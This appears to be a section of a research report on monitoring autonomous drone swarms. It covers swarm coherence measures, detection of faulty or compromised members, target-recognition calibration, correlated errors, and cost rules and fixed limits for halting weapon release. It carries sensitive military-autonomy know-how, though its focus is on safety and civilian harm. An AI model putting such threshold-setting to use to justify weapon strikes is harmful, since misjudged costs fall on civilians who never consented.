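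*Push sum with transmission failures* (Gerencsér and Hendrickx, 2015) describes the push-sum algorithm, which a group can use to find the average of its members' values. Each member holds a value and a weight, and the weight starts at 1. At each step, some member sends half of its value and half of its weight to a neighbour, which adds them to its own. The total value and total weight across the group never change. After enough steps, each member's value divided by its weight equals the average of the starting values.

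A lost message breaks this, because the sender has already given up half of what it held. If the first message from the eastbound aircraft is lost, the group's totals become 5 north, ½ east and a weight of 5½. If nothing else goes wrong, all six aircraft will settle on an alignment of 0.91 instead of 0.85, making the swarm look more aligned than it is. Gerencsér and Hendrickx proved that members still agree when messages are lost, but generally on the wrong figure.

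Members can send running totals, so that a later message makes up for a lost one, but this requires extra memory for every link. In *HARQ-based Quantized Average Consensus over Unreliable Directed Network Topologies* (2025), receivers acknowledge messages and senders repeat the ones that fail. This needs a working return link, which a swarm under interference may not have.

*The Impact of Communication Delays on Distributed Consensus Algorithms* (2012) reports that push-sum still reaches the true average when messages arrive late, whereas simpler averaging methods may not. But that average describes the swarm's headings from some seconds earlier, and the swarm may have turned since.

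A split causes a worse error. If the six aircraft separate into two halves with no link between them, one flying north and the other east, the alignment of the whole group is 0.71. But if each half starts a new calculation, it gets a perfect 1, because it can average only the members it hears from. Each half must therefore also count those members and compare the total with the number that should be there.

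Connectivity is harder to estimate than alignment, because the usual method needs many rounds of averaging to get λ₂ and the list of numbers that goes with it. *Adjacency-Based Spectral Proxy Control of Mobile Communication Agents* (del Castillo and Larroca, 2026) simulated mobile relays that used this list to decide where to move, with 20 random networks of each size. No network broke up when the relays had exact figures. When they estimated the figures in a few rounds of messages, 95% of the five-member networks, 15% of the eight-member networks and 20% of the ten-member networks became disconnected. Steering by the estimate, as these relays did, is riskier than only monitoring it, but a monitor limited to the same number of messages would have equally poor figures.

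Relying on what each member can sense nearby instead of on messages does not solve the problem. *PDE-Constrained MPC of Motility-Induced Phase Separation in Robotic Swarms* (2026) compared local and group-wide measures of how tightly simulated robots were clustering. Robots that could sense only others about to collide with them had too little information to infer the state of the group, even with calibration.

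Two tests from 2026 used machine learning instead. *One Future, Every Robot* (Gazzaev, Gavrilov and Muravyov, 2026) trained simulated robots to predict ten group measures a few steps ahead, including alignment, spread, connectivity and the number of clusters. Each robot used its own recent history and small messages from its neighbours. The robots trained in groups of 10 and 18 and were tested in groups of up to 108. In familiar conditions, the prediction error was 28% lower than that of a similar model trained to reconstruct raw positions and speeds. In larger groups or unfamiliar networks, it was 64–76% lower. The robots all shared the same compass directions and distance scale, which real aircraft with navigation faults may not. The tests measured only prediction accuracy, so they do not show how many faults a monitor would catch.

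The other test used real robots, though only eight. Raveendra, Mattson and Brown (2026), in *SyncSBC*, gave small wheeled robots a single distance sensor each and trained them to recognise whether the group was circling, gathering or dispersing. The classifier was more than 95% accurate on data held back from training. In one demonstration, the team halted one robot while the rest dispersed, and in another they gave two robots the wrong behaviour. The affected robots came to rate themselves as likely anomalies. Two demonstrations are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, and the method assumes that the network never splits.

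### Combining the measures

The table gives the figures for the six aircraft in seven situations, each just after the change.

| Situation | Alignment | Spread | Connectivity (λ₂) | Disagreement about the truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six fly north | 1.00 | 100 m | 1 | 0 m |
| One turns east by mistake | 0.85 | 100 m | 1 | 0 m |
| Three turn east on orders | 0.71 | 100 m | 1 | 0 m |
| One link breaks | 1.00 | 100 m | 0.27 | 0 m |
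| The halves end up 400 m further apart and lose contact | 1.00 | 277 m | 0 | 0 m |
| One misplaces the truck by 80 m | 1.00 | 100 m | 1 | 30 m |
| All six misplace the truck by the same 80 m | 1.00 | 100 m | 1 | 0 m |

A planned split lowers alignment more than a real fault does, so a monitor needs information on what the swarm is supposed to be doing. On the way to the target area, alignment should be high, spacing steady and the network connected. During a search, low alignment and a wide spread are normal, and old messages and areas that no member is covering are more useful signs of a fault. After a planned split, the monitor should calculate the measures separately for each subgroup and check that each has the right number of members. Before a strike, disagreement about the target and double assignments matter most.

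Keeping the measures separate is also better than blending them into one health score, where excellent alignment could hide a broken network. Comparing them can help identify the cause. If connectivity falls and disagreement rises, the members have probably stopped sharing information. If disagreement rises while the links are fine, a sensor or navigation fault is more likely, and the next step is to find the member responsible.

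Coherence is harder to monitor when a swarm changes phase, because the swarm needs time to settle. The quadcopters near Bordeaux took about 5 seconds to line up when the alignment rule became stronger and about 15 seconds to loosen up when it became weaker. Members may also change phase at different times. Raveendra and colleagues had their eight robots switch behaviour twice using a basic agreement method, and the gap between the first and last robots to switch was 18 seconds the first time and 26 seconds the second. An extra synchronisation step cut both gaps to about 0.1 seconds. Without a similar step, a monitor would compare some robots with the wrong phase for much of the gap. Choosing a threshold includes deciding how long the monitor should wait before raising an alarm.

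### Agreement on something false

The first and last rows of the table are identical, even though all six aircraft in the last row are wrong about the truck. The measures don't show this error because they track coherence, which is whether members act and think as one group, and a swarm can have that without correctness, which is whether its members' beliefs are true, or be correct without being coherent.

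*Adaptive Self-Calibration for Minimalistic Collective Perception by Imperfect Robot Swarms* (Chin and Pinciroli, 2024) studied 20 simulated robots that estimated how much of a tiled floor was black. If 95% of the tiles are black but a robot's sensor is right only 55% of the time, the robot sees black in about 55% of its readings. A robot that is set to treat its sensor as 95% accurate then estimates that the floor is about 55% black. When every robot has the same wrong setting, they can all agree on this estimate. In general, swarms with more overconfident robots settled on an answer faster but were less accurate, so quick agreement did not indicate a good estimate.

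Chin and Pinciroli also tried having each robot adjust its belief about its own sensor if its estimate differed too much from its neighbours'. This helped a lot when some robots were right, but less reliably when all of them started out wrong, so comparing a swarm's members with one another can't be relied on to expose an error they all share.

Gazzaev and colleagues found something similar in their learned predictors. Models trained directly on the group measures agreed with each other more closely than those using the team's own method, but their predictions were less accurate. The team also notes that robots that always predict the same constant agree perfectly.

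Shared errors can also spread from a single source. *Proactive–reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (Oğuz, Garone and colleagues, 2025) describes how occasional satellite-navigation errors can pass from robot to robot through shared estimates without any explicit sign of failure. Disagreement might rise briefly as the error spreads, then fall once all the robots have adopted it. A monitor that used only the latest level of disagreement would register this fall as a recovery.

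To catch an error of this kind, the monitor needs evidence from a different source. For position, that could be a landmark at a known location or a second method of navigation. For the tractors that the valley swarm mistook for trucks, it could be a different type of sensor, recognition software trained on other data, or a person looking at the picture.

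## How are faulty, hijacked or mistaken members found?

Group-level measures can show that a swarm has a problem without showing which member is causing it. That member may have a hardware fault, an adversary may have compromised it, or its target recognition may be wrong while everything else works. These problems leave different evidence. A worn motor changes how an aircraft flies, but a compromised member can fly normally while sending false reports. A member that mistakes tractors for trucks also flies normally, and it accurately reports what its software found.

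### Self-diagnosis and diagnosis by neighbours

A member that checks itself can use data its neighbours can't see, such as motor current and battery voltage. In *Fault Detection in Autonomous Robots*, Christensen tested self-diagnosis on real robots in three tasks. Neural networks learned to distinguish recordings of normal running from recordings made after a deliberately introduced fault. A hardware fault changes the sensor readings and how the control program responds to them, so a network can infer the fault even if no sensor measures it directly. A single network learned to detect several faults in sensors and motors.

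A robot can't report its own dead battery or crashed computer, because self-diagnosis needs both to be working. Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis (2017), in *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms*, give this as a reason for having robots check one another. A compromised member may also falsely report that it is healthy. Neighbours can detect both problems, but only from the member's movements and messages.

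### Missing heartbeats

The simplest check neighbours can make is whether a member is still running. *From Fireflies to Fault-Tolerant Swarms of Robots* (Christensen, O'Grady and Dorigo, 2009) describes a method borrowed from fireflies that flash in unison. Each robot has a counter that rises steadily. When the counter is full, the robot flashes its red lights and starts again from zero. A robot that detects a neighbour's flash moves its own counter forward slightly, so its next flash comes sooner. After enough rounds the whole group flashes together, and the robots treat any neighbour that stays dark as faulty. Flashing together lets a robot check all its neighbours at one moment instead of timing each one separately.

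A robot that finds a fault in itself can also stop flashing on purpose to signal the fault to the others. In tests on real robots and in simulation, Christensen found that the group detected failed robots correctly and promptly. With simulated self-repair, the group survived fairly high failure rates. *Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Multi-Robot Systems* (Khalastchi and Kalech, 2019) reports that moving robots synchronised faster than stationary ones.

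Detecting a robot that has stopped flashing takes at least one flash cycle. Waiting for several missed flashes takes longer but would avoid a false alarm each time one robot briefly blocks the view of another. Aircraft could send a regular radio message instead of flashing, but then a lost link would look the same as a crash. A bigger weakness is that a robot with dead motors keeps flashing unless it detects its own fault. Winfield and Nembrini found that such partly working robots did the most harm to their swarm.

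### Members that behave unlike the rest

To catch a half-working member, neighbours have to watch how it behaves. Tarapore and colleagues simulated 20 e-pucks in an arena three metres square. Each robot watched the neighbours within a metre of it and recorded six yes-or-no facts about each one:

- whether it usually had another robot within 15 centimetres
- whether it usually had one between 15 and 30 centimetres away
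- whether it was moving
- whether it often changed direction
- whether it turned when others were near
- whether it turned when none were near

The robots then shared their records and took the majority view on each fact.

An algorithm modelled on the immune system sorts the 64 possible patterns of six yes-or-no facts into normal and abnormal. It simulates cells that attack a pattern and cells that suppress the attack. If many robots show a pattern, the suppressing cells win and the pattern counts as normal, but if few do, the attacking cells win and it counts as abnormal. Similar patterns share cells, so the algorithm also tends to count a small variation on a common pattern as normal. Each robot collects results for nine seconds and the group then votes for one second, so the group reaches a new verdict every ten seconds.

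The robots learn what is normal from one another during the mission, so the method needs no flight plan to check against, which is an advantage in a distributed swarm.

The team gave one robot a fault and ran each combination of seven faults and five tasks 20 times, for ten minutes per run. In the four simpler tasks (gathering, spreading out, flocking and heading for a beacon), the group flagged the faulty robot 89% of the time on average for five of the faults. It flagged the robot 55% of the time when the front proximity sensors detected nothing, and 32% when the sensor that locates neighbours gave false positions. In the fifth task, finding and carrying resources, the group flagged the robot with false neighbour positions 1% of the time.

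Some of these misses happened because the robots hardly used the broken sensor in that task. In others, healthy neighbours moved out of the faulty robot's way, so its behaviour looked normal. In the valley search, neighbours that checked only Member 4's movements would not detect that it had lost its camera.

The group correctly cleared healthy robots 97–99% of the time, but small error rates add up across a swarm. If the group had a 2% chance of wrongly flagging each of 20 healthy robots, and these errors were independent, it would flag at least one of them about a third of the time. In practice, errors can cluster. In two flocking runs, between one and five robots took 40 to 120 seconds to find the flock, and the group flagged them for this abnormal behavior although their hardware was fine.

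The method also raised few false alarms when the whole swarm changed task. False alarms stayed at or below 1% on average, even when the robots switched one by one. They rose briefly to about 3% after the experimenters removed the resources the robots were collecting.

Tarapore, Timmis and Christensen (2019), in *Fault Detection in a Swarm of Physical Robots*, repeated the work with seven real robots in three tasks, and the robots reliably detected faults in one another. This is good evidence that the method works despite real sensor noise, but the test was small and the robots moved at laboratory speeds. An aircraft flying at 20 metres per second would cover 200 metres in the ten seconds between verdicts.

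### Members that wear out

Wear is harder to detect than a sudden fault because a worn robot differs only slightly from its neighbours, and the neighbours may be worn too. In *Detecting and Diagnosing Faults in Autonomous Robot Swarms*, O'Keeffe (2024) simulated up to 20 TurtleBot3s, small two-wheeled research robots. Each robot saves five-second recordings of its speed, turning rate and power use. O'Keeffe calls these recordings antibodies and gives each a level that starts at zero.

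Every 50 seconds, the robot compares each clip with its own last 50 seconds and with those of its neighbours. The level rises if the clip is typical of the robot itself and falls if it is also typical of the others. For motor faults in a group of ten, the rule is:

change in level = own match × (1 + 0.24 × known-fault match) − 0.3 × sum of neighbours' matches − 1.2

A match with recent behaviour can score from 0 to 4, and a match with a stored example of an earlier fault can score from 0 to 1.5. For example, a worn robot might have a clip that matches its own recent behaviour with a score of 3. The robot counts as faulty if a clip's level goes above 1, and it deletes a clip if its level falls below 0.

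| Situation | Calculation | New level |
|---|---|---|
| No neighbour moves this way | 3 − 0 − 1.2 | 1.8 (faulty) |
| Two neighbours have the same wear and also score 3 | 3 − 0.3 × 6 − 1.2 | 0 (not flagged) |
| The same, but the clip closely matches a known fault | 3 × 1.36 − 0.3 × 6 − 1.2 | 1.08 (faulty) |

The second row shows how worn neighbours can hide a fault, and the third shows how a memory of earlier faults can reveal it again.

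Checking the sensors requires a different measurement. A robot can't tell by itself that others have stopped detecting its signal, so the robots compare which others they can detect. If one robot detects another that can't detect it in return, the clip records the distance between them instead of speed and power.

O'Keeffe wanted the model to flag a robot once any part had worn below 75% of perfect condition. With one robot wearing out in a group of ten, the model flagged worn motors for a median of 64–78% of the time they were below this limit, or 79–86% with a memory of earlier faults. For sensors, the medians were 79–100%. The median false-alarm rate was zero in every case, but the version with the most memory of sensor faults raised at least as many false alarms as correct ones. It usually dropped the false alarms quickly.

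The model typically detected wear late, when motors were down to 40–60% of perfect condition, though robots could still get back to base until about 30%. At the average rate of wear in the simulation, a motor takes nearly four minutes to go from 75% to 57%. The model was much better at detecting sudden, complete motor failures, which it flagged throughout the run.

After detecting a motor fault, the model can also suggest a repair by finding the most similar stored fault. It correctly identified whether the left motor, the right motor or both had worn out in 87% of the genuine faults that it could compare with a stored one.

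The model was less reliable when robots had to stand still and wait for a communication link, because a stationary robot gives no evidence about its motors. Similarly, a munition may fly for an hour without using the mechanism that locks its warhead, so neither its neighbours' observations nor its own flight data can show whether the lock works.

### Faults that come and go

An intermittent fault may disappear before a 10-second vote or a 50-second comparison can detect it. Oğuz and colleagues look for such faults in the data robots pass to one another. Their swarm has a leader, and most robots learn their position relative to it through two "parent" robots. Before any fault occurs, each robot also sets up a backup route to the leader through robots it does not normally use.

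The robot then compares batches of readings from the normal and backup routes. It calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how probable the normal route's readings would be with a fault, divided by how probable they would be without one. If the ratio is unusually high for at least half of the backup routes, the robot switches to a backup. A timer stops it from switching back and forth too quickly, and it returns to the normal route once the readings settle.

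In simulations of 20 robots with one faulty parent, detection depended on how often the fault appeared. With a 1% chance of a fault, the robots detected about 22% of faults, and the false-alarm rate could reach 33%. With a 50% chance, they detected about 90%, and the false-alarm rate was below 10%. A central monitor that received every reading was 10–30 percentage points more accurate when faults were rare or the links were noisy. Rare faults are probably harder to detect because a few bad readings barely change a batch. This is a serious limit for weapons because one wrong position at the moment of a strike may be enough to cause harm.

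The team also simulated 200 robots with a 10% chance of a fault each second. Without protection, the formation broke up within 25 seconds, whereas nearly all the protected robots were still in place after 30. When the chance then rose to 35% for 20 seconds, the protected swarm lost about half its robots. The delay in detecting a fault depends on how many readings a robot collects before it compares them. The method relies on a fault-free leader and at least one sound route, so it gives little protection if interference misleads the whole group's navigation.

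### Limiting false reports from compromised members

A compromised member is harder to find than a broken one because it can send false reports that look plausible. Suppose six aircraft estimate how far east of a landmark a truck is. Five of them report −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 metres, and their average, zero, is correct. The sixth, compromised by an adversary, reports 600 metres, which raises the average to 100 metres.

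The result is worse if the swarm has no central station and each aircraft repeatedly averages its estimate with its neighbours'. If the compromised aircraft keeps sending 600 whatever it receives, the other five move closer to that figure in every round until all six agree on it.

In *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013) analysed a defence that discards extreme values. The designers first choose F, the maximum number of compromised neighbours that any healthy member should have to tolerate. In each round, a member drops the F highest of the reports above its own estimate, or all of those reports if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the lowest reports below its estimate, then averages the remaining reports with its own estimate.

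With F = 1 and all six aircraft in contact, the aircraft at 0 drops the reports of 600 and −4 and averages the remaining values, −2, 0, 2 and 4, to get 1. If the compromised aircraft sends a less extreme value to avoid being dropped, it can still shift the result, but only within the range of the healthy aircraft's starting estimates, which limits the error here to four metres.

This guarantee depends on how the members are connected. In a ring of six aircraft, each receives reports from only two others. If three neighbouring aircraft start at 0 and the other three start at 10, each aircraft on the boundary drops the one report that differs from its own value. The two halves never agree, even though no member is compromised.

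The condition that prevents this is called robustness. A network is *r*-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of members, at least one group contains a member with *r* or more neighbours outside its own group. (2F + 1)-robustness guarantees agreement when no healthy member has more than F compromised neighbours. For F = 1, a 3-robust network is therefore enough. Six aircraft that are all in contact with one another meet this condition, because the smaller of any two groups has at most three members, each with at least three neighbours outside the group.

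Algebraic connectivity (λ₂), which measures how well a network holds together, doesn't reliably show whether a network passes this test. In the middle row of the table, the aircraft form two triangles, with each aircraft linked to one aircraft in the other triangle.

| Network of six aircraft | Links per aircraft | λ₂ | Guaranteed to agree with F = 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 1 | No |
| Two linked triangles | 3 | 2 | No |
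| All in contact | 5 | 6 | Yes |

The linked triangles have twice the λ₂ of the ring, but each aircraft can still discard its only report from the other triangle. Tolerating false reports therefore takes many more links than staying connected does, and jamming or terrain may remove those links when the swarm most needs them. The swarm must also authenticate its members, because if an adversary could pose as several aircraft, the number of false members would easily exceed F.

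Discarding extreme reports may also remove the correct one, for example when only Member 3 can see behind the ridge. The rule limits the effect of a false report but does not prove which member is compromised. A member whose reports the others keep discarding deserves a closer look, but that alone is weak grounds for treating it as hostile.

### Making false reports expensive

Another approach gives each member a limited budget for influencing the group. *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, 2023) tested this with up to 24 physical robots that estimated the colour mix of a floor. A "Byzantine" robot is one that sends wrong information, whether through a fault or an attack. The robots kept a shared record, a blockchain, that no single robot could rewrite.

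A robot had to stake tokens to submit a reading. It got them back if the reading fitted the group's estimate and lost them if it didn't. Harmful robots eventually ran out of tokens and could no longer affect the result. The team also simulated more than 100 robots to study larger groups and longer runs.

Unlike discarding extremes, tokens give the swarm a record of which members have been wrong before. This makes them useful against a member that keeps sending bad data. They are less useful against a member that behaves well for most of a mission and sends one false target report near the end, since it will still have tokens to spend. A shared record also needs regular communication. If the swarm splits behind a ridge, each half will continue its own version, and the two may conflict when contact returns. The floor in the experiment did not change, so the robots had time to take many readings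 of the same thing, but a swarm tracking a moving vehicle would not have that time.

### When most members are wrong

Outlier detection and the token system both use the majority as the standard, so they can treat healthy members as faulty when most of the swarm is wrong. In O'Keeffe's simulations of ten robots, false alarms were rare when up to five were wearing out. From six onwards they increased, especially in the versions with a memory of earlier faults, because healthy robots had become the outliers. In a token system, a healthy minority would lose its tokens for the same reason.

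Discarding extremes fails too if more members are compromised than the designers allowed for. Even when all members are in contact, more than half must be sound. Compromised members can also cause trouble if they form a majority in just one part of the swarm. If three of the ten aircraft in the valley are compromised, the seven healthy ones outnumber them. But if the ridge cuts off a group of four that includes all three, the one healthy aircraft there is outvoted three to one.

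An error that most members share can be detected only by comparing their behaviour with an outside standard, such as a stored model of normal behaviour. Tarapore and colleagues describe earlier work in which each robot simulates what its neighbours should be doing and compares this with what they do. This can expose a majority fault, but it works poorly when the environment changes in ways the model does not cover. The memory of known faults in O'Keeffe's model can also expose a majority fault, but only one similar to those it has met before. Combining a stored model with live comparisons between members makes sense because the two methods fail in different conditions. If they conflict, the swarm may need outside evidence to tell which is right.

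### Members that misidentify targets

None of these methods would flag the aircraft that mistake tractors for trucks, so a monitor has to examine the recognition software itself.

Recognition software usually gives each detection a confidence score, so one safeguard is to ignore detections with low scores. This works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that detections with a score of 90% are correct 90% of the time. To measure calibration, testers group detections by score, find the gap between the average score and the actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of detections in its group.

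Suppose the software makes 100 detections. It gives 60 of them a score of 95%, but only 48 of those (80%) are correct. It gives the other 40 a score of 70%, and 26 (65%) are correct. The gaps are 15 and 5 percentage points, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that many accurate image classifiers were badly overconfident, and that a simple correction helped a lot. A classifier produces a raw number for each label, then converts these numbers into confidence scores. The correction divides all the raw numbers by the same constant before the conversion. If the raw numbers are 4 for "truck" and 1 for "tractor", the confidence score for "truck" is 95%. Dividing both numbers by 2 lowers it to 82%. For one network on a standard set of small photographs, the correction cut the calibration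 error from over 16% to under 2%.

The correction changes only the confidence, so the software still labels the tractor a truck. It also depends on the test images resembling those in the field. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) tested classifiers on images with increasing blur, noise and other distortion. Calibration got worse as the distortion increased, even for classifiers that were well calibrated on clean images. Good scores at midday are therefore weak evidence of how the valley swarm will perform in low sun and dust.

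A separate check can test whether an image is unlike anything in the training data. It may measure how far the image's features are from those of the training images, or run several differently trained networks and compare their outputs. In the tests by Ovadia and colleagues, groups of networks generally performed best on distorted images, but running several at once takes computing power that a small munition may not have.

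Checks for unfamiliar objects work much better when the object looks very different from those the software was trained on. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared many methods on a large photograph collection. One simple method treats low confidence as a sign of unfamiliarity. Given a familiar image and an unfamiliar one, it picked out the unfamiliar one about 85% of the time when the unfamiliar image was very different, but only about three-quarters of the time when it was similar. Guessing would be right half the time. A tractor with a trailer looks a lot like a truck, so it is one of the harder cases. Software can also misidentify an object it was trained on, and an unfamiliarity check won't catch that.

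### Cross-checks and shared mistakes

A different type of sensor can provide better evidence. Dust that confuses an ordinary camera may have less effect on radar, and a thermal camera doesn't depend on sunlight. But the second sensor must measure something that distinguishes the objects. A tractor and a truck can both have hot engines, so a thermal camera might confirm the mistake. Both readings must also come from the same object. If a member's position is wrong by 80 metres, as Member 7's was, the swarm could match that member's picture of a tractor with another member's radar reading of a real truck.

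A second opinion is less useful when both sources tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of two recognisers mislabels a tractor as a truck 10% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both mislabel it is 0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9.

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Chance that both call the tractor a truck |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 (always the same) | 10% |

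If two recognisers always make the same errors, the second adds no information. The swarm's confidence can still rise if its software assumes that the reports are independent. Suppose a truck and a tractor are equally likely at first, and one report of a truck makes a truck nine times as likely as a tractor. The swarm's confidence that the object is a truck is then 90%. If three members report a truck and the software multiplies the odds, it gets 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1, or 99.9%. But if all three run the same model on nearly the same view, the confidence should stay at about 90%.

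Errors by members running the same model are not always this closely correlated. A member on the other side of the road may see the trailer hitch clearly and identify the tractor correctly, so a second look from a new angle is more useful than one from beside the first aircraft. A change in distance or lighting can help in the same way. But a shared gap in the training data may still cause the same error from every angle.

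Using different models helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. This figure does not carry over directly to a drone's target recogniser, which is a different technology. But developers of image recognisers also often share training data and methods, so software from two suppliers may make the same mistakes. The only way to know is to test the models on the same difficult images and count how often they fail together.

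During a mission, a person can check a sample of the swarm's detections to measure its accuracy in current conditions. Small samples give only rough reassurance, because even if someone checks 30 random detections and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be nearly 10%. The person should judge each picture before seeing the software's label, so that the label does not influence the answer.

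## What threshold should trigger a stand-down?

A monitor can usually only estimate the probability that a swarm is unfit to continue, using measures such as message age or disagreement about a target. Someone must set the probability at which the weapons stop. A lower threshold stops more faulty swarms but also more healthy ones.

### Comparing the costs of two mistakes

Let *p* be the probability that the swarm is unfit, *H* the cost of halting a fit swarm, and *C* the cost of letting an unfit one continue. Halting is a mistake only if the swarm is fit, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × H. Continuing is a mistake only if the swarm is unfit, so its expected cost is p × C. Halting is the cheaper choice when p × C is greater than (1 − p) × H, which rearranges to:

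p > H / (H + C)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derived this rule for software that sorts cases into two classes. It can be right to act on something that is probably false, as when a bank refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives an equivalent formula that doctors use when a diagnosis is uncertain. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very likely, because it can kill quickly, but they want near certainty before starting chemotherapy.

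Two invented missions show how much the threshold can vary. In the valley search, halting a fit swarm may let some trucks escape, while letting an unfit one continue may kill a farming family. In the other, interceptor drones protect a warship from attack drones, far from any civilians. Halting a fit swarm there could lose the ship, while letting an unfit one continue would mostly waste interceptors. The last two columns give the expected losses when there is a 10% chance that the swarm is unfit.

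| Mission | H | C | Threshold | Cost of halting | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valley search | 2 | 98 | 2% | 1.8 | 9.8 |
| Ship defence | 60 | 20 | 75% | 54 | 2 |

The same evidence should therefore trigger a stand-down for the valley swarm but not for the interceptors. Only the ratio of H to C matters, so they can be measured in any common unit.

Elkan warns against measuring costs from different baselines. A planner might count the trucks' escape as a cost of halting and their destruction as a benefit of continuing. That counts the same trucks twice, which doubles H and raises the valley threshold to almost 4%.

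The probability also has to reflect how common faults are on the mission. Suppose developers train a monitor on flights of which half are faulty, and it gives a 90% probability of a fault, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 2% of real flights are faulty, Elkan's correction for the change in base rate lowers the odds to 9 × 0.02/0.98, a probability of about 16%. That would still be high enough to stop the valley swarm but far too low to stop the interceptors.

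### Who sets the costs?

The user has to supply H and C, because the formula does not. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* makes the same point about medicine. But the harm and benefit of a treatment mostly fall on the same patient, who can usually consent to it. In the valley, the army bears H, while most of C falls on farmers who are not asked for their consent.

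This is a good reason to doubt that civilian harm can be given a numerical value. A number also looks more exact than it is, and a commander who badly wants to continue can raise H until the threshold allows it. The law of war does forbid attacks in which the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, but it gives no formula for weighing one against the other.

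But every threshold implies a ratio, even if nobody writes it down. A 2% threshold implies that an unfit swarm does 49 times as much harm as a needless halt, while a 20% threshold implies only four times as much. The rule is therefore more useful for showing what a proposed threshold implies than for calculating the right one. Lawyers and senior officials can then object to the ratio before the mission.

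A research memorandum from CNA, an American defence research organisation, presents its ethical requirements for autonomous systems as questions that acquisition staff can use to write specifications and commanders can use as a risk checklist. Officials and commanders could divide the work of setting thresholds in a similar way. Officials would set the value of C and the highest permitted threshold, and the commander would estimate H for the mission. During the mission, the operator could lower a threshold but not raise it.

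### Limits that no military gain can override

The alternative to weighing consequences is a fixed limit on risk. US rules for commercial space launches, in eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, set limits that every launch must meet, regardless of the payload's value. The expected number of casualties among the public may be no more than one in 10,000. The risk to any one member of the public may not exceed one in a million, or one in 100,000 for workers at neighbouring sites.

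The rules also require a rocket's safety system to end the flight if valid data show that the rocket has crossed a safety limit, or if the rocket is nearing a condition that could disable the safety system and might then cross one. Losing tracking data can also require ending the flight, if the rocket might cross a limit by continuing. Designers must allow for the delay before the system acts and set limits that avoid ending a flight when doing so would endanger the public more than letting it continue.

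Some of the limits assume the failure has already happened and cap the average number of casualties that would follow, in one case at 0.01. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, prefers this kind of measure for some purposes because it avoids the large uncertainty in failure probabilities. That uncertainty is at least as great for a new weapon swarm. A commander may not know how often the software mistakes tractors for trucks, but can estimate how many people a mistaken strike would hit.

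For a swarm, fixed limits could block weapon release when a member has left its permitted area, its position error exceeds a set distance, or nobody has verified the target. The last limit has a basis in treaty law. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) examines what the duty to verify targets requires when a machine narrows down the candidates in several stages.

Fixed limits still require a value judgement, because someone has to choose the number, and even a limit of one in 10,000 accepts some risk. But they prevent anyone from relaxing the limit during the mission in exchange for other benefits. They fit best as an outer boundary, with the cost rule deciding cases inside it.

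A search found no published numerical threshold for standing down a real weapon swarm, though classified ones may exist. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in weapon systems* directive requires a weapon to end an engagement or get more operator input if it cannot keep the engagement within its set constraints. This works as a fixed limit, but the directive attaches no number to it. If ten Ukrainian drones did cut their links before attacking, as Small Wars Journal reports, only a rule already programmed into them could then have stopped them.

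### How false alarms add up

Suppose a monitor checks each of 50 healthy swarm members once a minute for 20 minutes, and each check has a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm. If the 1,000 checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Cutting that to 5% would require a per-check false-alarm rate about 20 times lower.

In practice, checks are seldom independent. If a member's sensor is slightly off, all 20 of its checks may give the same wrong result. The chance of at least one false alarm would then be only 5%, but the alarms would come 20 in a row. If a gust made all 50 members look faulty at the same moment, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 2%, but the monitor would flag the entire swarm. In both cases, the average is still one false alarm per mission.

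Even with a good monitor, most alarms can be false. If one mission in ten has a real fault, and the monitor always catches it but also raises an average of one false alarm per mission, there are ten false alarms for every real one, so an alarm has only a 9% chance of being real. Under the cost rule, that chance is high enough to justify stopping the valley swarm but not the interceptors.

A rate of 0.1% is also optimistic. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) tested several methods on data from real drones with damaged propeller blades. When set to catch 80% of the faults, the best method had a false-alarm rate of 20.4%. The paper justifies this rate on the grounds that a missed fault does more harm than a false alarm, which is reasonable for deciding which aircraft to inspect. But at that rate, a monitor checking 50 healthy swarm members would wrongly flag about ten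 of them in every round. The paper also reports detection rates of 81–93%, depending on the damage, at a 5% false-alarm rate, but even that would mean two or three false alarms per round.

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how the standard collision warning system on airliners began to give too many unnecessary alerts as air traffic increased. Such alerts distract pilots and can make them trust the system less. A swarm operator who has seen ten false alarms may likewise ignore a real one.

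### Voting between monitors

Having several monitors vote can cut false alarms. Suppose three monitors watch for the same fault, and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real fault. The table compares independent errors with errors correlated at 0.3. The correlated case assumes that all three monitors give the same result 30% of the time and act independently otherwise.

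| Rule for raising the alarm | False alarm, independent | Miss, independent | False alarm, correlated | Miss, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single monitor | 1% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 3.0% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 2.8% | 0.32% | 5.0% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 27% | 0.30% | 22% |

If the monitors' errors are independent, a two-out-of-three vote misses fewer cases of degradation than a single monitor and cuts false alarms more than thirtyfold. The reduction in false alarms is only about threefold when the errors are correlated. Voting gains nothing if the monitors always make the same mistakes, as three that rely on one camera might.

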